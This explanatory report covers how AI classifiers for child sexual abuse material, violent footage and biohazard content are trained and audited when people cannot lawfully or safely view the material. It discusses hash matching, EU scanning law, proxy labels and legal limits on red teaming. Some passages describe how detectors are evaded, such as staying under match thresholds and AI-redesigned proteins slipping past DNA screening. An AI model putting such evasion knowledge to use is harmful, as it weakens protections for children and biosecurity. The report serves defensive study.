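# Supervising AI judgments on material that human overseers must not view

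## Why some machine judgments cannot be checked by looking

AI systems now sort a great deal of material that people would rather not see, or may not lawfully see. They classify whether an uploaded photograph shows the sexual abuse of a child, whether a video is too violent to leave up, and whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a biological weapon. Developers normally train such systems on examples that people have labelled, and test them by having people look at some of the results. With this material, looking may be a crime, harm the viewer, or spread dangerous knowledge. Companies, hotlines, police forces and researchers have developed several partial substitutes for looking, but they disagree about how far to trust them.

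Before a company releases a model that makes images from written descriptions, it needs to know whether the model can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning imagery of the sexual abuse of a child, which in many countries includes realistic imagery made by AI. Keeping such images out of the training data does not guarantee that the model can't produce them. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that a model can combine things it learned separately, such as adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. The company would like to test for this by red teaming, as it does for other kinds of misuse. In red teaming, staff deliberately try to make the system fail so that they can find and repair its weaknesses. But if an attempt succeeded here, the staff would have created CSAM and would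 possess it.

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that because US law bans both possessing and creating child sexual abuse material (CSAM), "it is illegal to red team AI models with CSAM—even simulated". OpenAI acknowledges that the ban protects children but says it also makes safeguards harder to test. According to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), attempting to generate such material is illegal in several jurisdictions, including the United States, even if the test produces no image and whatever the tester intended.

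OpenAI's sentence is somewhat broader than the law. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, trace the American position to a 2002 Supreme Court ruling that free speech protects wholly synthetic pictures unless they are obscene or show an identifiable real child. Congress responded in 2003 with a ban tied to obscenity. Some conceivable outputs would therefore be lawful, but that hardly helps the company, which would have to make an image before learning whether it was lawful. Obscenity also depends on community standards and on whether a work has serious artistic or scientific value, and nobody can determine those from the image alone.

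In practice companies do only limited testing. The video company Runway promises in *Our Approach to Child Safety* to test before release "to the extent legally permissible". The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, describes most companies as relying on "indirect and imperfect methods", and Kale and colleagues note that some developers report avoiding such tests altogether. Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) warns that even in lawful tests, illegal images sometimes turn up when nobody sought them, and the company must then report them. Britain has legislated for a testing defence, but it does not yet operate. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a Stanford proposal for an American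 safe harbour.

### How people ordinarily check a classifier

The usual routine is easiest to follow with a harmless example, such as an online marketplace that wants to keep handguns off its site. Staff look at tens of thousands of photographs and label each one "handgun" or "not handgun". Engineers use most of the labelled photographs to train a classifier, a model that scores each new picture and flags it if the score passes a set threshold. They then test the classifier on the photographs they held back, comparing its answers with the staff's labels. Sellers change what they upload, so once the classifier is live, staff keep looking at a sample of the pictures it has judged, including ones it let through. They correct any mistakes they find, and the corrected labels are used in the next round of training.

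Someone has to choose the threshold. The general moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) returns a score for each category of harm as well as a yes-or-no flag, so developers can set their own threshold instead of using the flag. The invented figures below show the effect of changing the threshold. They assume a million uploads, of which 1,000 are actually harmful, so the prevalence (the harmful share of uploads) is 0.1%.

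| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Misses (bad items not flagged) | 100 | 400 |
| False alarms (innocent items flagged) | 8,100 | 150 |
| Precision (share of flagged items that are bad) | 10% | 80% |
| Recall (share of bad items flagged) | 90% | 60% |

Raising the threshold prevents 7,950 false alarms but misses another 300 bad items. Prevalence matters as much as the model does. If only 100 of the million uploads were bad, the same classifier at the high threshold would catch 60 of them and still raise about 150 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 80% to 29%.

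Precision is easy to measure. At the high threshold, someone opens the 750 flagged items and counts how many were flagged correctly. Recall is hard to measure because the 400 misses are scattered among 999,250 unflagged items, roughly one in every 2,500. OpenAI's human experts review content only after a classifier has flagged it. A company that reviews content this way can learn a good deal about its false alarms but nothing about its misses.

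François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) report in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that teams who do not know how their detection tools err set thresholds wrongly, send human reviewers to the wrong places, and sometimes stop using the tools. Fewer than five commercial classifiers exist for imagery not previously catalogued, and their makers published almost nothing about performance until November 2026.

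OpenAI then released a CSAM classifier along with its error figures. It had trained and tested the model on access-controlled data from past cases, in partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of such material. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier detected about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. The gap may be different on live services, depending on how closely the test set resembles the material there. But without held-out labels on real material, nobody would have known about the gap, and nobody outside the companies that make rival classifiers can tell whether those have one too.

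### What each barrier breaks

For CSAM, the usual way of training and testing a model fails at the labelling stage. The law forbids a developer to gather the pictures, even with good intentions, so its staff cannot label them, its engineers cannot train on them, and it has no held-out set for testing. The ban is this strict partly for deterrence and partly because every viewing revictimises the child in the picture.

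Kale and colleagues list some options open to developers in the United States. A developer may obtain the digital fingerprints of known images, may in certain cases extract numerical summaries from CSAM it has detected on its own platform, and may gain access to the images themselves through a partnership with a hotline or the police. The live audit is more feasible than the earlier steps, because American platforms must report CSAM once they become aware of it, and somebody usually has to look before reporting. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that OpenAI gives its classifier only to organisations that have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. These reviewers see only what the system flagged, so they still cannot check its recall.

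With graphic violence, every step in the routine remains possible, but the steps that require people to view the material expose them to trauma, and the harm grows with the number of viewings. A company may generally collect footage of a beheading for moderation purposes, label it, and keep it for testing. Training a model on the footage harms nobody, and neither does rerunning a finished classifier on an old test set. The harm falls on the people who label the footage and on those who audit live decisions, which is work that never ends. An employer can reduce the harm by having people view less footage, but this leaves fewer labels, a smaller audit sample, and less certain error estimates.

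An information hazard is true information that could enable serious harm if it spread. To label a chatbot's answers about biological weapons as dangerous or harmless, someone must first have dangerous answers to label, and must know enough biology to tell a method that would work from one that merely sounds technical. The finished training set separates the dangerous answers from the useless ones, so leaking it would be worse than leaking the unsorted answers. The held-out test poses the same problem more sharply, because outsiders have to take the score on trust unless the developer publishes the test, and then anyone can read it. Here the risk depends less on how often people look at the material than on how many people see it, what they already know, and how many copies exist. A contractor may learn something new from reading a protocol once, even if a specialist who already knows it would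 learn nothing from rereading it.

Findings about detectors can be hazardous even when nobody could learn anything from the underlying pictures. Mai and colleagues describe a team that builds a screening method for abusive models and discovers how to defeat it. In computer security, the custom is to warn whoever can fix a flaw and delay publication until they have. This custom transfers badly because no body coordinates the warnings and some of the services concerned make their money from the abuse. In response to the general worry about disclosure, François and colleagues argue that offenders find weaknesses anyway, so secrecy mostly keeps defenders from learning about them. The two positions are closer than they sound. Telling a platform that its classifier misses four in ten images of one kind is quite different from publishing a new technique for evading the classifier, and Mai and colleagues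 see little added risk in documenting tricks that offenders already use widely.

### Who may look

There is nearly always an authorised expert, a person whom law, clearance or contract permits to view or produce the restricted material. For CSAM, these are chiefly police officers and the analysts of reporting hotlines. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes the British hotline's "legal permission to view, assess and retain" such imagery. In 2025 the hotline's analysts assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. With some images, they can tell that the scene is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the event never happened. An outsider without that knowledge would label those images wrongly, even with legal permission to view them.

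Almost any adult may legally view violent material, and companies employ moderators to review it. The natural candidates for reviewing hazardous biology are the few scientists with the right training and a clearance or contract that binds them to secrecy. Suriyakumar and colleagues list bioweapons among the subjects where the expertise for reliable evaluation may be scarce, and they add that judging such outputs can be a psychological burden.

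These barriers overlap, so removing one does not remove the others. CSAM is illegal to possess and traumatic to view, and research on how offenders evade detection is hazardous to publish. If a government authorised a company's staff to generate CSAM for testing, they would still have to view the output and decide how much of their findings to publish.

### Material that arrives and material a model could make

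A platform that screens uploads judges material that already exists. The company with the unreleased image model has to judge what the model could produce, and that evidence does not exist until somebody generates it. According to Kale and colleagues, American hotlines are allowed to hold CSAM and train detection systems on it, but not to generate it, so the people best qualified to label an upload cannot test a model. Police are allowed to do both, though they may lack the budget or the technical skill.

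Prevalence is also harder to define for a model's outputs than for uploads. Some fixed share of uploads is harmful, even if nobody knows what it is, but the harmful share of a model's outputs depends on the requests it is given. The Technology Coalition gives the example of 500 harmful outputs, which is a rate of 50% in 1,000 attempts but 0.005% in 10 million. The count may also rise only because the testers have improved.

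Where the law and their own safety allow, testers send AI systems direct requests for harmful material. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism gave more than 130 AI systems hundreds of prompts imitating people who were organising terrorist activity, and that 60% of the systems failed. Nobody outside law enforcement could lawfully run the equivalent test for CSAM in the United States. The problem also extends beyond one company testing one model, because users of model-sharing sites upload small add-on files that specialise an image generator. One site reported hundreds of thousands of new files in a single month. Suriyakumar and colleagues want to screen these files by measuring how each one changes the generator's internal activity, without producing any images.

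### Four substitutes for looking

One answer is hash matching, which means acting only on files whose short digital fingerprints match a list compiled by people who could lawfully view the originals. Another is to train and test on lawful or harmless stand-ins. For example, Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, studied whether image models could still draw a child wearing glasses after their training data was filtered. A third proposal is to authorise more experts to work on the real material. A fourth is to use a machine judge, an AI model that labels or grades the material so that people need not see it.

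Many organisations use more than one of these methods. OpenAI, for example, combines fingerprints, classifiers and human reviewers. People disagree about how far to rely on each method, partly because they disagree about whether results obtained on stand-ins hold for the real material and whether anyone can count misses by sampling what a system let through. They also disagree about whether a person must look at the material before a company closes an account or sends a report to the police, and how much harm to reviewers the extra certainty justifies.

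## The case for acting only on material already judged: hash matching

A hotline analyst views a file, decides that it shows the sexual abuse of a child, and adds its fingerprint, or hash, to a list. Any platform that uses the list can then recognise the picture if somebody uploads it again and remove it "without anyone having to see it first", as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026) explains. Advocates of hash matching accept that somebody has to look at forbidden material, but they want this to happen once per picture and the viewer to have the legal right to look. Software handles every later copy and only has to determine whether two files hold the same picture.

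Whether a file matches a known image is a much easier question than whether a picture shows abuse. An analyst judging a new photograph may have to estimate a teenager's age or work out what was happening outside the frame, and trained people sometimes disagree. But the analyst can take time, consult colleagues and use knowledge of the case that isn't in the file. If the verdict is wrong, the hotline can review the picture and remove its entry from the list, and the correction reaches every platform that updates its copy. A classifier that wrongly flags a family's beach photograph is harder to correct, because no single entry inside it caused the mistake.

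Hash matching also reveals little about a platform's users. If a photograph is not on the list, the platform learns nothing from the comparison about what the photograph shows. For many victims, the recirculation of old pictures is itself an injury, and it can continue for decades after the abuse has ended. Hannah Swirsky, head of policy at the Internet Watch Foundation, says that knowing more platforms can stop the sharing is "a lifeline" for victims.

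### Known and new material in EU law

Someone who accepts these arguments may still want classifiers as well, to find pictures that are not on any list. Members of the European Parliament have argued hardest for limiting scanning to listed pictures, and their dispute with national governments has already interrupted the legal basis for scanning once.

An EU directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, and since December 2020 it has covered webmail and messaging apps. A company therefore needs an exemption to scan its users' private messages for CSAM. The EU created a temporary exemption in 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026. When the European Commission proposed extending it by two more years, Parliament attached conditions. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*, members voted by 458 to 103 to let companies scan only for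 material already identified as CSAM or flagged as suspect by a user, a trusted flagger or an organisation. Companies could scan only the messages of people or specific groups whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected of a connection with such material. Birgit Sippel, the German Social Democrat in charge of the file, said the narrower scope was necessary for a framework that would "withstand judicial scrutiny".

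National governments, which negotiate through the Council, wanted the old exemption extended unchanged. Agence Europe reported that the talks had reached an impasse on 16 March 2026. Ten days later Parliament voted 311 to 228 against prolonging the exemption, and it lapsed on 3 April. According to CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*, the lapse left providers without a specific EU framework for voluntary detection.

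The exemption came back in July, although more members of the European Parliament voted on 9 July to reject the Council's text than to keep it, by 314 to 276 (*Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*). Rejection at that stage requires a majority of all members, including those absent, so the text survived. Parliament amended it to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. According to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026), governments completed the adoption on 23 July. France welcomed the range of content that companies could look for but regretted the exclusion of encrypted messages.

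The exemption now runs until 3 April 2028. Its text, in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), covers known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. The text drops Parliament's limit to known material but still treats that material differently. A person must confirm new material or suspected grooming before the provider reports it, but a hash match needs no such confirmation, regardless of how much weight a court later gives to a match that nobody has opened. Providers must also publish how many false alarms each technology produced, but they need not publish an estimate of how much it missed.

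The same argument continues over the permanent law. At least nine governments favour letting companies search for known material, new material and grooming, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November summarised in the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Several others would leave out grooming, and some want known material only. Parliament's negotiators still insist that searches be limited to known material and specific users, and approved by a judge, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). The two sides have provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out. They hope to finish on 8 December 2026, but important points were still unsettled on 2 December, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026). If the talks fail, the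 interim rules stay in force.

Parliament's negotiators have combined two demands that address different worries. Limiting searches to known material reduces the number of innocent pictures that software flags and strangers then open, but not the number of innocent people whose messages are scanned, because hash matching has to compare everybody's pictures with the list. The demand for named suspects and a judge addresses this second worry. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that any text permitting mass surveillance would be unlawful and would fail in court, an objection that would apply even to a perfectly accurate hash list. The EU's data-protection authorities were closer to the first worry when they criticised the Commission's original proposal in 2022. They expected AI tools that scan private communications for previously unseen images and grooming to make mistakes,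 as well as to be deeply intrusive.

Governments that want the wider scope reply that scanning only for known material finds older crimes and misses new ones. No analyst has yet seen the pictures of someone whose abuse began last month. Hash lists also grow only if somebody finds new material to add, which is a practical problem even for supporters of the narrow scope. Parliament's March text allows new material to come in through reports from users and trusted flaggers, and police seize more in investigations. But when two offenders exchange pictures in a private chat, neither is likely to report them.

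### How software recognises a picture

The simplest kind of fingerprint is an exact, or cryptographic, hash. A program runs all the bytes of a file through a fixed formula and gets a short string of characters. Identical files always give the same string and different files almost never do, so a match is very strong evidence that two files are the same. But changing even one pixel of an image completely changes the string, so a photograph no longer matches its original hash after an app compresses it for sending.

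A perceptual hash is meant to survive such changes. It records roughly what a picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar hashes. Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, recommends perceptual hashes over exact ones because they find more harmful content. One widely used perceptual hash is PDQ, which Meta has made freely available. The program shrinks the picture to a small greyscale grid and measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark in it. For each pattern it writes a 1 if the pattern is stronger than the median and a 0 if it is weaker, which gives a string of 256 bits. To compare two pictures, the program counts the positions at which their strings differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. At a common PDQ threshold, two pictures match if their strings differ in 31 positions or fewer, about 12% of the total.

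We can estimate how often unrelated pictures would match by luck if we treat their two hashes as 256 pairs of coin tosses. Each pair differs with probability one half, so the expected distance is 128, and the standard deviation is √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. A distance of 31 is therefore (128 − 31) / 8, or about 12, standard deviations below the average. The exact probabilities for distances from 0 to 31 add up to roughly 1 in 10³⁷. A service that compared a billion uploads with a list of ten million hashes would make 10¹⁶ comparisons, so it should never expect to see a match by luck.

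False matches do occur, though, because real photographs are not as random as coin tosses. Two pictures of dark text on a white page share most of their broad patterns of light and dark, and so do two plain studio portraits with the same pose and background. Raising the threshold catches more altered copies of listed pictures, but also more of these look-alikes. Mistakes in the list cause errors too. If an analyst has wrongly listed a lawful picture, every match to a copy of it will be a false alarm, even though the software is working correctly. If that picture is popular, it could cause more trouble than thousands of look-alikes.

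So the 1 in 10³⁷ figure is of very little use for predicting how a working system performs. An operator has to measure the false-match rate on real, innocent pictures, and even a tiny rate can produce many false matches. If one innocent file in a million matches something on the list, a service that scans a billion files gets 1,000 false matches. As with a classifier, the share of matches that are right depends on prevalence. If 10,000 of the billion files are on the list and the software finds them all, 91% of its matches are right, but with only 100 listed files the figure is 9%.

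Apple tried to deal with false matches in 2021, when it planned to match photographs on users' own devices before they reached its iCloud storage. Its published security review assumed a false-match rate of one in a million per picture, which was worse than its tests had suggested, and set a threshold of 30 matching pictures before anyone at Apple could review an account. A user with 100,000 innocent photographs would on average have 0.1 false matches, and the chance of reaching 30 would be negligible if the errors were independent. They might not be, because someone who takes forty nearly identical pictures of the same scene may get forty false matches together. An offender with 29 listed pictures would also stay below the threshold. Apple shelved the plan in 2022 after criticism that mostly concerned scanning on people's own devices and who would decide what went on the list.

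### Who checks the list

The case for hash matching depends on the original verdicts, so list-keepers check them carefully. At NCMEC, more than one analyst reviews a picture before its hash goes on the shared list of confirmed CSAM. A second review catches careless errors and some disagreements about age, but analysts with the same training may make the same mistakes.

NCMEC also engaged Concentrix, an outsourcing company, to audit the list by examining the images and videos behind the hashes and judging them against the definition in US federal law. NCMEC reported that 99.99% of the reviewed files met that definition. Because the reviewers looked at the material itself, the audit is far better evidence than a sample of user complaints would be. An error rate of 0.01% would still leave about 500 wrong entries on a list of five million hashes, and the harm they did would depend on how widely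 people shared the files.

The audit measured the precision of the list. It could not measure how much of the world's CSAM the list leaves out, and it did not test how often any platform's software wrongly matches an innocent picture to a listed one. A picture that meets the American definition also may not meet another country's, since countries differ over drawings and other borderline material.

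Members of the public cannot repeat even this check, because they are not allowed to look at the pictures and list-keepers keep the hashes secret. Offenders could use the hashes to find out which pictures would go undetected. The secrecy worries people who have no sympathy for offenders, because a government could press a platform to add photographs of a protest to its list, and users would see no difference in how the system worked.

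Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer addressed the problem in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023) with three cryptographic protocols for systems that match users' content without revealing the list to users or unmatched pictures to the service. The first lets outside groups approve a list and lets users verify, without seeing its contents, that the system is using the approved version. For instance, the system could require approval from child-protection organisations in several countries, so that no single government could secretly add a picture. The second lets the operator prove that a particular lawful picture, such as a famous photograph of a demonstration, is not on the list. The third guarantees that users eventually learn of false matches against their own content.

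These proofs would let outsiders check some claims about a list they are not allowed to read, and would make it much harder to swap one list for another in secret. They would not establish that a listed picture shows abuse. Somebody still has to decide that by looking, and the groups that approve the list could be careless or under pressure. The proof about a lawful picture helps only if somebody thinks to ask about that picture. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot settle whether people should trust such a system.

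### Searching the training data of AI models

Hash lists were made to check uploads, but they also work on the huge image datasets used to train AI models. They gave researchers a lawful way to examine these datasets, which most of them could not legally have browsed.

LAION-5B is a public dataset of about 5.85 billion captioned links to web images. Developers used all or part of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes a search of the dataset for CSAM. Thiel began with entries that LAION's classifier had scored as very likely to be sexually explicit and sent their links to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing service, which compared the images with known CSAM. He also searched for images that closely resembled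 the matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose analysts may lawfully view such material, then checked results independently. The search found 3,226 suspected entries, and external checks had confirmed 1,008 of them when the study came out.

The outside verification mattered a good deal at this scale. The 1,008 confirmed entries amount to about one in every 5.8 million links. Running a system with a false-match rate of one in a million over the whole dataset would have produced some 5,850 false matches, several times the number of confirmed images. Thiel reduced false matches by starting with a small, suspicious part of the dataset, and the Canadian analysts could remove any that remained.

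It also meant that Thiel's count was too low. The search skipped anything that LAION's classifier had not scored as explicit, many of the links had gone dead, and no hash list is complete. The lack of a confirmation for an entry does not mean that anyone has cleared it. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a cleaned version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and from the Stanford work. This removed the links from later downloads but did not change any model already trained on the pictures.

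Amazon later found far more suspected CSAM in its own training data. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports during 2025, the vast majority from Amazon. The company had compared material gathered from the public web with hashes of known CSAM, and said it removed what it found before training its models. It also said it had deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold, which produced a high share of false positives.

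For cleaning training data, that is a reasonable choice. A false match removes one innocent picture out of billions, while a miss may leave pictures of a real child's abuse in the training data. The choice is harder to justify when all the matches are sent to NCMEC, because somebody there has to deal with them. NCMEC told Bloomberg that Amazon's reports left out where the pictures had come from, so investigators could do nothing with them. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how much abuse material was in the data. It isn't even a count of the distinct pictures Amazon found, since popular images appear on the web many times over.

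### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA from genetic sequences sent by laboratories have a similar problem. Most orders are for ordinary research, but a few sequences could help somebody build a dangerous virus or toxin. To recognise these orders without making anything dangerous, many companies compare each order with a list of sequences from known threats and ask an expert to review any match.

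Secrecy is harder to handle with DNA than with pictures. Customers do not want to show their sequences to a central screening service, because the sequences may be trade secrets. An up-to-date list of biological threats is also an information hazard, especially if it includes threats not yet widely known. SecureDNA, a free screening system that Baum and colleagues describe in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), can report a match without showing the order to the servers or the list to the customer. Software breaks the order into short pieces and disguises them mathematically. Several separate servers, each with only a share of a secret key, then transform the disguised pieces so that the system can compare them with list entries transformed in the same way. Baum and colleagues tried it on 67 million base pairs, or letters, of DNA from providers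 in the United States, Europe and China.

A copied photograph still looks like the original, but a protein can keep its function after a designer has changed much of the sequence that encodes it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used openly available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing tens of thousands of variants on a computer, and ran the corresponding sequences through four screening programs. The programs recognised the natural versions well but could not reliably detect the redesigned ones.

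The researchers told the makers of the programs before they told the public, and worked with them on repairs. Afterwards the programs caught an average of about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their original function, leaving about 3% undetected. Laboratory tests would show which variants still function, but they would require making dangerous proteins, so the team made none and relied on computer predictions instead. If those predictions were poor, so was the choice of variants used to calculate the 97%.

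Wittmann and colleagues also limited access to the data and some of the methods. Researchers apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which checks their identity and intended use, and stricter conditions apply to the more hazardous parts. Other specialists can therefore examine the result, though most readers of the paper cannot. The repaired programs have moved some way from recognising listed items towards estimating whether an unfamiliar sequence would act like one of them, which is an uncertain judgment about new material.

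### Material that nobody has judged yet

The main weakness of this position is that hash matching cannot detect new pictures, because a picture is not on any list until an analyst has found and judged it. Better hashing cannot fix this, since a program that flagged every picture resembling abuse would be a classifier. Image generators make the problem worse. An offender once had to abuse someone to produce a new picture of abuse, but can now generate many at home.

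Under rules that Ofcom finalised on 16 November 2026, Britain's largest platforms will also have to use tools for detecting CSAM that has never been fingerprinted. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that the duty covers only content that users share publicly and will begin in February 2027 if Parliament approves. Ofcom extended hash matching at the same time, requiring pornography sites to use it against CSAM and other platforms to use it against terrorist material.

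Hash matching works somewhat less well for terrorist material. A picture of a child's abuse is illegal whoever posts it, so an analyst's judgment of it can apply to every copy. But the same few seconds of an extremist video may be propaganda on one account and part of a news report on another, and the two copies can have the same hash.

The British rules and the European Parliament's position conflict less than they seem to, because Ofcom's new duty concerns public posts, while Parliament is trying to limit the scanning of private messages. Someone could consistently support both on the view that a false alarm does less damage when the picture was already public. Ofcom has a separate power to order a company to use accredited detection software on private messages. The government's accuracy standards for accreditation came into force only in September 2026, and Martin notes that Ofcom has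 not announced any tool that meets them.

Ofcom dropped a parallel plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically, saying it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for CSAM images. Outsiders have little to check that confidence against except the error figures OpenAI published for its own classifier the same month. The Internet Watch Foundation, which compiles one of the main hash lists and calls hash matching "tried and trusted", still welcomed the duty to look for material that is not on the list.

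## The case for lawful stand-ins: proxy labels and synthetic examples

Software that finds abuse images no analyst has seen must learn from examples. Some researchers and companies argue that developers can teach it most of what it needs with lawful stand-ins, without anyone on the team holding an illegal file. CSAM usually combines features that occur separately in family albums and adult pornography. If an image generator can combine these features without having seen them together, as Kale and colleagues warned, a detector might learn to recognise the combination without having seen it either.

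Supporters of stand-ins would keep real material away from most models even where the law allowed its use, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct training pictures from a finished model. Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*, note that the British government forbids even the police to train models on its Child Abuse Image Database. A model trained only on lawful pictures carries much less risk of revealing illegal ones, so its developers can publish it, other researchers can check it, and police forces can share it.

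The Technology Coalition, an industry association, applied similar reasoning to testing in its July 2026 guidance. It advises companies to use child-safety and legal experts to decide which risks they can test directly and which require "lawful proxies or adjacent scenarios". Cretu and colleagues' test with a child wearing glasses is one such proxy. The Coalition concedes that legal limits restrict what testing can reveal, but maintains that companies still learn a good deal about how their safeguards fail. It offers no way to estimate how much a lawful test misses. That depends on how testers build the stand-in, and there are at least four ways to do so.

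### Splitting the category into lawful parts

A developer can split the task of detecting CSAM into two easier ones, detecting whether a picture shows a child and whether it is sexually explicit. One model can learn the first task from ordinary photographs labelled with people's ages, and another can learn the second from adult pornography mixed with everyday pictures. These are called proxy labels because they describe permitted material, and the system uses them to infer the forbidden category. It flags a picture only if the models classify it as both showing a child and sexually explicit. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024) sets out this design for a Polish hotline. *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection* (2020) describes a European police tool that combined more kinds of evidence, including faces,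 body parts and file names, into a score from 0 to 9.

Splitting the category has a drawback, because the system misses a picture if either detector misses it. Suppose the explicit-content detector has a recall of 0.94 on abuse pictures and the child detector has a recall of 0.90. Out of 1,000 abuse pictures, the first detector catches 940. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the second catches 90% of those, or 846. The combined recall is then about 0.85, and the system misses 154 pictures, more than either detector would miss alone.

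In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, since both detectors may miss a dark or blurred picture. This overlap improves recall, because the system loses a picture if either detector misses it, and shared misses reduce the total number lost. However the errors are related, recall must lie between 0.84 and 0.90. It is lowest if the detectors have no misses in common, so that the system misses 160 pictures, and highest if all 60 of the first detector's misses are among the second's 100, so that the system misses only 100.

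The recall of each part matters much more. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) compared three detectors, and the best found 75.3% of the images that contained children. Replacing 0.90 with 0.753 lowers the combined recall to about 0.71, assuming independence. The calculation is valid only if both figures hold for CSAM itself, which a developer with only lawful images cannot check.

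*Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most thorough systems of this type, built by a Brazilian team and tested on real material. It uses seven existing models, covering nudity, pose, objects, rooms, skin tone, and age and gender. Each converts a picture into a set of numbers, and a small final model learned to combine them using 2,138 images held by Brazil's Federal Police, 836 of them abuse images. Only the police handled the images. In repeated tests on pictures left out of training, the system found about 87% of the abuse images, and about 89% of the images it flagged were abuse. It could also show officers how much each part contributed to a decision.

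The final model still had to learn from the real images, and it is the one component the team cannot distribute. The result also partly reflects the mix of pictures in the police dataset. Ernesto and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on abuse and non-abuse images, so guessing scores 50%. On the part of the dataset they used for choosing between versions, the nudity model alone scored 90.5%, the best combination of models scored 91.9%, and the age and gender model scored below 60%. Because the dataset contains only 286 pictures of adult pornography, a system could do well there by detecting nudity and largely ignoring age. Such a system would do much worse on a website full of adult pornography.

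The same dataset counts a picture as abuse only if it shows a child of 13 or younger. This leaves out older teenagers, who are also children under the law of many countries and whose age is the hardest to judge from a picture. The age model also needs a visible face, and about 10% of the dataset's images show none. When a police officer reviewed how the system had grouped the pictures, one group consisted of images with missing or hard-to-detect faces, and most of that group was abuse. The age estimate therefore tends to be missing for the pictures where it would be most useful.

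The explicit-content half has its own difficulty because adult pornography differs from what hotlines receive. Gutfeter and colleagues trained a classifier on material from the Polish hotline, and it separated explicit from non-explicit pictures there with 89.57% accuracy. When they trained it only on adult pornography and everyday photographs, accuracy on the hotline's pictures fell to 70.99%. Labeling every test picture explicit would have scored about 64%. Lawful pictures did help the classifier recognize innocent ones. An early version, trained only on hotline material, had flagged people eating and close-ups of hands, and the team removed these false alarms by adding a first round of training that included everyday photographs.

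Even two perfect detectors would miss context. Nudity in a family's bath-time photograph is usually innocent, while a picture without visible nudity can be criminal. In the Polish data, more than 9% of the pictures that analysts classed as neutral showed intimate body parts, and more than 12% of those showing sexual activity showed none. Coelho and colleagues recount interviews in which police officers said that other pictures of the same child, found alongside the one in question, can be a better clue than nudity. Software that judges one picture at a time cannot use that clue. Lawful training data can also introduce mistakes. For example, the nudity model in the Brazilian system placed girls in swimwear close to adult pornography and boys in swimwear further away.

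### Rooms and childhood photographs

Some stand-ins teach a skill that is useful to investigators without defining abuse. Coelho and colleagues call these "proxy tasks". By their definition, a proxy task must be related to recognising CSAM and should reproduce police working conditions, such as few labelled examples and modest computers.

Researchers who can't look at the material have difficulty choosing a related task. *Seeing without Looking* (Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues, 2022) proposes using software to examine a forbidden dataset on police premises and giving researchers a description of its contents, such as the ages, objects and types of scene, but no pictures. Work of this kind, along with conversations with officers, led Coelho and colleagues to choose recognising indoor rooms as their task, because most of the material is made indoors. Recognising a room can help officers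 group and sort seized pictures.

Researchers trained a model on public photographs of rooms, then gave it five labelled examples of each type of room and had it assign every new picture to the type it most resembled. The last step compares pictures without altering the model, so officers can use real examples without the model learning from them. The method was right 73.5% of the time on public photographs. A Federal Police agent then labelled 374 pictures from a police collection that included abuse images. Accuracy on the 374 pictures was 63.4% when the five examples of each room type also came from that collection.

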